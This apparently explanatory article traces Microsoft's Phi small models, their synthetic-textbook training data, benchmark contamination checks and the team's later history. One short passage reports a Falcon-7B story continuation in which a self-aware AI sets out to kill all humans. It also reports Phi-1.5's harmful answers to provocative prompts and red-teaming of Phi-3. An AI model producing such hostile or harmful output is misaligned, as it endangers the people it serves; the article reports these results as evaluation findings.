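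Eldan and Li also used small models to study how language models work. In a model with 1 million parameters, they found a neuron that was most active where a story introduced its main character. The two neurons they examined in GPT2-XL had no apparent role. The evidence covers only a handful of neurons, and Eldan and Li called it preliminary.

### Why the group chose code

The next project applied the same idea to something useful. Bubeck and his colleagues chose programming because a large dataset already existed in The Stack, a collection of openly licensed source code. They measured performance with HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem describes a function for the model to write, and a computer tests the code, so nobody has to judge the answer. Models with about a billion parameters had already done reasonably well on these problems, and the group could train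 one of that size on the GPUs it had.

The group used HumanEval even though several of its researchers had argued against relying on benchmarks in the Sparks paper. This time, however, the group controlled the training data and could search it for the test questions. The work took about a month. Bubeck recalled that the score rose by ten points a week and that they declared victory at 50%. Judging changes to the data by one score risks keeping changes that suit HumanEval's 164 problems but don't help with programming in general.

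That June, *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented the resulting model, Phi-1, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Suriya Gunasekar was the first of 19 authors and Yi Zhang the second, and Bubeck, Eldan, Yin Tat Lee and Li were among the last five. Gunasekar and Zhang had both worked on LEGO, and Gunasekar had spent years on the theory of which solutions gradient descent tends to find. The paper does not give each author's contribution.

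### The Phi-1 recipe

Phi-1's design was conventional, and the researchers put their effort into the data. When they read random samples of The Stack, they found many files that would teach a beginner little. Some depended on other files, some only set constants or arranged buttons, and some had their one interesting step hidden in long, undocumented functions. They guessed that a model would learn better from text that was clear, self-contained, instructive and balanced, like a good textbook.

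They began with more than 35 million Python files and samples from The Stack and StackOverflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, containing over 35 billion tokens in total. Rating everything with GPT-4 would have cost too much, so they used it to rate about 100,000 samples, under 0.3% of the total. They prompted it to assess each sample's "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". They used an existing code model to convert each sample into a list of numbers, and trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, to predict GPT-4's ratings from those numbers. They then used the classifier to filter the rest. A file of short functions for measuring distances scored high, for example, and one that set some twenty variables to empty values scored low. About 6 billion tokens remained after filtering.

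GPT-3.5 then wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks, which mixed explanations with short programs. One passage defines a singular matrix, works through an example and gives a function that tests whether a matrix is singular. The researchers varied the topic and the intended reader in each request to avoid the repetition Eldan had seen in the stories.

They trained the model on the filtered code and the textbooks together for about eight passes, or a little more than 50 billion tokens in total. At this stage it solved 29% of the HumanEval problems.

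Finally, they trained it on about 880,000 short exercises with solutions, totaling about 180 million tokens. Each exercise described a Python function for the model to complete, as HumanEval problems do. GPT-3.5 wrote these too, and this time the researchers got variety by constraining the function names. Phi-1's HumanEval score rose to 50.6%, and it scored 55.5% on MBPP, another benchmark of basic Python problems.

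The main training took under four days on eight A100s, which were powerful GPUs at the time, and training on the exercises took seven more hours. The total of roughly 800 GPU-hours doesn't include the computing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used to write and grade the data, or the trial runs during the month of development.

### The scores in June 2023

These were strong results for such a small model in June 2023, though later models have far surpassed them. The table gives the figures that Gunasekar and colleagues collected for some competing models, with a dash where they had none.

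| Model | Parameters | Tokens in dataset | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 1.1 billion | 236 billion | 14.0% | 35.0% |
| Replit-Finetuned | 2.7 billion | 525 billion | 30.5% | – |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | – | 47% | – |
| **Phi-1** | **1.3 billion** | **7 billion** | **50.6%** | **55.5%** |
| WizardCoder | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 57.3% | 51.8% |
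| GPT-4 | – | – | 67% | – |

The exercises affected the HumanEval score more than the model's size did. A version with 350 million parameters scored 45% after the same training, compared with 29% for the full-sized model before it trained on the exercises. Either the exercises were an unusually good way to teach programming, or they resembled the test.

There is some evidence that the exercises taught Phi-1 more than the test requires. They did not use Pygame, a library for writing games, but after training on them the model could write a working program with a bouncing ball. Before that training, it called the right functions but did not follow the instructions. The researchers suggested that the exercises had helped the model organise knowledge from its earlier training. They showed only a few such examples, so it is unclear how often this happened.

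### Exercises that resemble the test

One HumanEval problem asks for the two closest numbers in a list, and one of the exercises asks for the two closest holes on a line. The two share hardly any words, but the same program solves both. GPT-3.5 wrote the exercises, and Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged that the model might be biased towards functions like those in HumanEval.

The standard check for contamination looks for long runs of identical words. It found four HumanEval questions that shared 13 consecutive words with an exercise, and all four were false alarms. This check would miss an exercise that posed the same problem in different words, so the researchers also compared programs by meaning and structure. They measured similarity in meaning using the lists of numbers that a code model assigns to each program, and similarity in structure using syntax trees, which show how a program's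 parts fit together but leave out comments and variable names. They then deleted the exercises that resembled a HumanEval problem and repeated the final training without them.

At the mildest setting, which removed 42,500 exercises, 71 of the 164 problems had a close match among the original exercises and 93 did not. Converted from the paper's percentages, the numbers of problems solved were:

| Model | 71 problems with a close match | 93 problems without one | All 164 |
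|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 58 | 25 | 83 |
| Phi-1 retrained without the matches | 53 | 30 | 83 |
| StarCoder, with a helpful prompt | 41 | 27 | 68 |

Retraining did not change Phi-1's total score, so the score did not depend on those near-copies. But before retraining, Phi-1's lead over StarCoder came entirely from the problems with a close match, and it did slightly worse than StarCoder on the rest. After retraining, it led on the rest by only three problems. StarCoder also did much better on the problems with a close match than on the others, which suggests many of them are standard tasks that are easier for any model.

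The strictest setting removed 354,000 exercises, or 40% of them, including many that only vaguely resembled the test problems. The retrained model solved 74 problems, and StarCoder solved 68. The researchers described this as a large margin, which overstates a difference of six problems. Of the 48 problems that still had no match at this setting, StarCoder solved 15 and the retrained model solved 13.

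The study rules out word-for-word copying in the exercises and makes it unlikely that close copies produced most of the score. Similar problems in the textbooks or the filtered code could still have raised the score, because the researchers pruned only the exercises. Their similarity measures could also have missed some matches.

The group's second check did not rely on searching the data. A separate team, with no access to the exercises or the finished model, wrote 50 deliberately odd problems. One was to write a function that sorts and joins two lists, squares some of the entries, drops the small ones and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 0.52 and StarCoder 0.51. The 350-million-parameter version of Phi-1 scored 0.45, and the full-sized model trained without the exercises scored 0.37.

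Phi-1 and StarCoder differed by only 0.01 on the 50 unfamiliar problems, which is too little to be meaningful. The small version of Phi-1, which had beaten StarCoder on HumanEval by 45% to 33.6%, now trailed it. Gunasekar and colleagues nevertheless wrote that Phi-1 was significantly ahead of StarCoder and that the models ranked in the same order as on HumanEval. The fairer reading is that Phi-1 was about as good on unfamiliar problems as a model twelve times its size. This was still a remarkable result for such a cheap model, but its HumanEval score had made it look better than StarCoder.

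### Sensitivity to wording

Phi-1 was trained on tidy text and short exercises, so it handled untidy or long requests badly. Grammatical mistakes in a request made its performance much worse. It could write a three-layer neural network on request but failed when the researchers asked for four layers, which made the request longer. It tended to succeed again when they added a line at the top that loaded the right software library.

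In another test, the researchers described a moving point and specified that under one option "x stays unchanged". Phi-1 wrote code that set x to zero. When they changed the phrase to "x stays at x", the code was correct. Phi-1 also had trouble with counting and layout. Asked for a window with two text fields and three buttons, it produced three text fields and misplaced a button. HumanEval reveals little of these weaknesses because its problems are short and cleanly written.

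The group also had no good way to measure how varied its synthetic data was. The researchers knew they had 880,000 exercises but not how many were minor variations on the same few tasks. Eldan told Turing Post that variety was the main challenge in creating a dataset from nothing. For example, he said, a model asked to list all common-sense facts will repeat the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones.

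### Dependence on larger models

The group could not have built Phi-1, a small model, without much larger ones. The researchers used GPT-4's judgements to select its training code and GPT-3.5 to write its textbooks and exercises. They noticed many errors in GPT-3.5's text and expected GPT-4 to write better material. Even so, Phi-1 scored slightly higher on HumanEval than GPT-3.5. Gunasekar and colleagues thought it plausible that a model could outperform the one that generated its training data on one narrow task.

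The title *Textbooks Are All You Need* exaggerates the role of synthetic textbooks. They made up less than one-seventh of the main training data, and the rest was code and discussion selected from the web. Later research favors such a mixture over textbooks alone. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different combinations of web and synthetic text. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse than models trained only on web pages. Models trained on one-third textbooks and two-thirds web pages overtook the web-only models after about 20 billion tokens. The study measured how well models predicted English prose, so it does not directly test a training mixture for code.

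More recent work has also reduced the need for a large teacher. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had models rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables and mathematics problems. For most purposes, a model with about 1 billion parameters did the rewriting as well as one with 27 billion. Much of the variety comes from the original pages, whereas Eldan had to create it with random words. Niklaus and colleagues cite Phi-1 as an early example of filtering text by educational value, which developers now do routinely.

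Bubeck's next question was whether the approach would work beyond programming. The group tried it on common-sense reasoning with its next model, Phi-1.5.

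## How Phi became a product and what happened to the group

Phi-1 could write short Python functions and little else. Over the next ten months, the group extended its method to ordinary language, and Microsoft turned the results into a line of products.

### From code to common sense

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) presented Phi-1.5 in September 2023. It had the same design and 1.3 billion parameters as Phi-1 but was trained on a much broader set of textbooks. The researchers chose 20,000 topics in areas such as science, daily life and how people infer what others think, and language models wrote about 20 billion tokens on them. To keep the text varied, the researchers included samples of web pages in the prompts. They exaggerated in describing the training data as almost exclusively synthetic, since 6 billion of the roughly 27 billion tokens were filtered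 code from Phi-1's training data.

They also trained two variants to find out how much web pages would help. One learned only from filtered web pages and code, and the other from a mixture of web pages, code and synthetic text. The effect of the synthetic text depended heavily on the test:

| Benchmark | Web only | Phi-1.5 | Mixture | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 60.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
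| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | under 3% | 40.2% | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 57.1% |

Llama 2 is a Meta model trained on ordinary text. Phi-1.5 and the mixture model solved the arithmetic problems by writing short programs. Synthetic text greatly improved arithmetic results but made no difference on HellaSwag, which the researchers thought depended more on memorised knowledge. The synthetic textbooks also contained exercises with answers, so the model had been trained on the kind of task used in many benchmarks.

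Training on textbooks also changed the model's tone. The researchers had several models continue a passage in which an AI has just become self-aware. In the continuation from Falcon-7B, which was trained on web pages, the AI would try to kill all humans, while in Phi-1.5's it would try to understand the motives behind the instructions it had received. Eldan later told Turing Post that synthetic text had a big safety advantage because the model that generated it had already been through safety training. Phi-1.5 still gave unacceptable answers to 34 of 86 provocative prompts, compared with 54 for Llama 2.

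### Phi-2

That December, Microsoft Research announced Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters. The developers added web pages selected for their educational value. They also transferred what Phi-1.5 had learned into the larger model, which sped up training. They trained Phi-2 on 1.4 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text. This took 14 days on 96 A100 GPUs, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1,500 for Phi-1.5.

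The announcement claimed that Phi-2 did better than the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, at coding and mathematics. The accompanying table shows Phi-2 ahead in coding, by 53.7 to 38.3, but behind in mathematics, by 61.1 to 64.1. It also trailed in the other three categories, by between 0.4 and 7.3 points. These were still impressive results for a model with a twenty-fifth of the parameters.

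### Phi-3 and the move into products

Bubeck became Microsoft's vice president of generative AI research at the start of 2024, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Poaches Leading Microsoft AI Expert in Coup for ChatGPT*. In April he helped launch Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters that Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud service. Versions with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters followed in May.

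Bubeck told Turing Post that small models made sense when a customer needed millions of quick, cheap answers and could tolerate some errors, or when private data had to stay on a device. He also hoped to give instructions to his watch while running. Microsoft adapted Phi-3-mini into Phi Silica, a model built into Windows for its new Copilot+ PCs.

The developers of Phi-3 enlarged and refined the data they had used for Phi-2. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two phases of training, the first mostly on web pages, for general knowledge, and the second on more strictly filtered pages and synthetic text, for reasoning. The developers deliberately filtered out some accurate information, such as the result of a particular Premier League football match, which might help a large model but would take up capacity that a small model needs for reasoning. Phi-3-mini had weaker factual knowledge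 as a result. It scored 64.0% on TriviaQA, which tests such knowledge, compared with GPT-3.5's 85.8%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it scored 68.8%, close to GPT-3.5's 71.4%.

Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 were research models without chat or safety training. The developers added both for Phi-3, and a separate Microsoft team tried to provoke harmful answers so that the developers could train the model not to give them. The developers also compressed Phi-3-mini to about 1.8 gigabytes and ran it on an iPhone 14 without an internet connection, at more than 12 tokens per second.

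The table shows how the models and the number of people credited for them grew. The MMLU scores come from different test set-ups, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens seen in training | MMLU | People credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | about 50 billion | – | 19 |
| Phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 37.6% | 6 |
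| Phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 56.7% | 26 |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 68.8% | 129 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | 84.8% | 27 |

The Phi-1 paper (Gunasekar et al.) had 19 authors, all of whom worked on Phi-2. An expanded version of the Phi-3 report, which also covers the later Phi-3.5 models, including one that handles images, lists 129 authors. It gives their affiliation as Microsoft, whereas the earlier papers gave Microsoft Research. The list does not show who formally moved to the product side with Bubeck.

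### Testing Phi on new problems

Scores like these depend partly on how the tester asks the questions, though contamination is a more serious problem. The Phi-3 developers found that putting two hash signs before each question noticeably improved Phi-3-mini's results on many benchmarks, but they left the signs out of their published tests.

Microsoft Research acknowledged this risk when it released Phi-2 and pointed to the contamination study of Phi-1. That study could not show that Phi-2 was free of contamination, because Phi-2 was trained on far more text. The developers had also tested Phi-2 on Microsoft's private datasets, where it did better on average than Mistral 7B, a French model, which beat all the Llama 2 models. They published the ranking without the scores, so outsiders could not check it.

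Researchers at the data company Scale AI ran a test that was easier to interpret, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). They wanted to check a widespread suspicion that many models had trained on benchmark questions, so they paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They called the collection GSM1k.

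The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. The researchers showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to find the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In another check, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. The new problems were therefore no harder, so a model that had really learned arithmetic should do about equally well on both sets.

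| Model | Old problems | New problems | Gap in points | Gap with another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, short input | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, long input | 75.7% | 74.6% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium, short input | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium, long input | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
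| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The gaps come from unrounded scores. "Short" and "long" refer to how much text each version can process at once. Changing the prompt shifted some gaps by several points, so a small gap for one Phi-3 model is weak evidence of overfitting. But 11 of the 12 Phi gaps are positive, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the family was systematically overfitted to the old test, meaning that its scores on that test overstated its general ability.

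The overstatement was large enough to change how Phi-2 ranked against Llama 2 70B. Phi-2 beat the larger model by 1.4 points on the old problems but lost to it by 4 on the new ones. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, which it could not have memorised, so it had real ability, but less than its score on the old problems suggested.

The gaps don't prove that Phi's developers trained on GSM8K. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old questions tended to have larger gaps, as expected if they had seen those questions, but the relationship was weak. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers might also collect training data resembling a benchmark, or choose the version of a model that does best on it. Synthetic data is another possible cause. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models in the study, was trained on synthetic data but did not assign an especially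 high probability to the old questions. The researchers suspected that the synthetic data had exposed it to the solution steps but not the questions. Phi's synthetic exercises could have had the same effect, but the study did not test this.

### Phi-4

The group's most thorough response to these doubts came with Phi-4 in December 2024. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that searching the training data could not rule out contamination. They therefore tested the model on the November 2024 editions of the AMC 10 and AMC 12, American school mathematics contests held after they had finished collecting their training data. They looked at the results only after fixing every training setting. Phi-4's average score over 100 attempts at each of the four tests was higher than those of models of similar size and some much larger ones.

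This is strong evidence that Phi-4 had not simply memorised competition mathematics, but it covers only that subject. As their other safeguard, the developers had written a private benchmark, PhiBench, with original questions on tasks such as debugging programs and finding errors in proofs. Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that the developers call its teacher, on the public benchmarks for competition mathematics and graduate-level science. But GPT-4o led by 72.4 to 56.2 on PhiBench, even though the developers had used that benchmark to guide their choices for Phi-4. PhiBench tests a wider range of skills, so contamination may not explain the reversal, but Phi-4 had surpassed its teacher only in certain subjects.

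Phi-4 also took far more computation to train than Phi-1, which needed about 800 GPU-hours on slower chips. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives Phi-4's training time as 21 days on 1,920 H100 GPUs, or about 970,000 GPU-hours.

Synthetic text made up 40% of Phi-4's training data, and rewritten web pages another 15%. The rest was ordinary web pages (15%), code (20%), and academic papers, books and similar sources (10%). The developers created 50 kinds of synthetic data, most of them starting from a passage or question that a person had written. For example, they had a model answer each collected question several times. They discarded the question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if none did. They also gave a model existing code and had it write instructions for producing that code.

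They also tested the claim in the title *Textbooks Are All You Need* more directly than before, by training a model with 13 billion parameters on synthetic text alone. The model scored 12.1 points higher than Phi-3-medium on HumanEval but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, and it made up more facts. The TriviaQA deficit shrank to 7.7 points when rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, which indicated that synthetic text was good for teaching reasoning but that a model also needed web text to learn about the world.

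Another new technique focused on what the developers called pivotal tokens, the one or two tokens that can determine whether a solution to a mathematics problem succeeds. To find them, the developers cut a solution off at different points, had the model finish it many times from each, and checked how often the final answer was correct. If a single token sharply raised or lowered that rate, they trained the model to prefer the better choice at that point. The worse choice was often valid too. To solve one equation, Phi-4 could multiply both sides by each denominator in turn or cross-multiply in one step, and it got the right answer more often when it cross-multiplied. After this stage of training, its score on GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, rose from 47.3% to 53.6%.

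Phi-4 remained weak in areas its training emphasized less. It followed detailed formatting instructions badly, sometimes answered that 9.9 was smaller than 9.11, and could make up a biography for an invented person. It answered very few questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The developers trained it to decline such questions more often, which slightly lowered its score on the test, because they thought users would prefer a refusal to a wrong answer.

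### Departures

Bubeck left Microsoft before Phi-4 came out. According to Tech.co, Microsoft confirmed in October 2024 that he was joining OpenAI to "further his work toward developing AGI", and said it looked forward to continuing the relationship through his new job. The Computer History Museum's short biography of him lists him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Eldan later joined OpenAI too, according to a note Turing Post added to its interview in 2025.

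Most of the original team stayed with the project at least until Phi-4. Sixteen of Phi-1's 19 authors are among the 27 people credited on the Phi-4 report, including Bubeck, Eldan, Yuanzhi Li, Yin Tat Lee, Gunasekar and Yi Zhang. The report lists everyone under Microsoft Research, even Bubeck, so it doesn't show who still worked there. Microsoft Research credited the Phi models to its Machine Learning Foundations team when it announced Phi-2, but the title page of the Phi-4 report names no team. In the report, Abdin and colleagues thanked Ece Kamar, Doug Burger and Peter Lee of Microsoft Research for their support.

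### After Phi-4

Abdin and colleagues had chosen not to make Phi-4 compete with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This improves their results but costs more. QwQ, a downloadable reasoning model, averaged 124.5 out of 150 on the same AMC tests, but it used four times as many tokens as Phi-4 and had more than twice as many parameters. In April 2025 Microsoft released a reasoning version of Phi-4, which it described in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025).

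A smaller version, Phi-4-mini, was the built-in language model of Microsoft's Edge browser for about a year. On 19 November 2026, Microsoft replaced it with Aion Instruct, a model with 2.3 billion parameters that anyone can download. Microsoft considers Aion Instruct smaller and faster than Phi-4-mini and about as good at everyday tasks such as summarising web pages, according to Faisal's *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *微軟Windows本機AI將換新模型 參數減少近4成、輸入容量增至9倍* (2026) that Microsoft also plans to replace Phi Silica in Windows with an Aion model in late January 2027. The new model has almost 40% fewer parameters than Phi Silica and can process nine times as much text at once.

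The Phi name is therefore disappearing from the two products that brought it to the largest number of ordinary users, but researchers are still improving synthetic textbooks. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) organised the generated text at the level of whole books, which improved the training data for two model set-ups. It trained each version only once, so it could not measure how much the results vary between runs.
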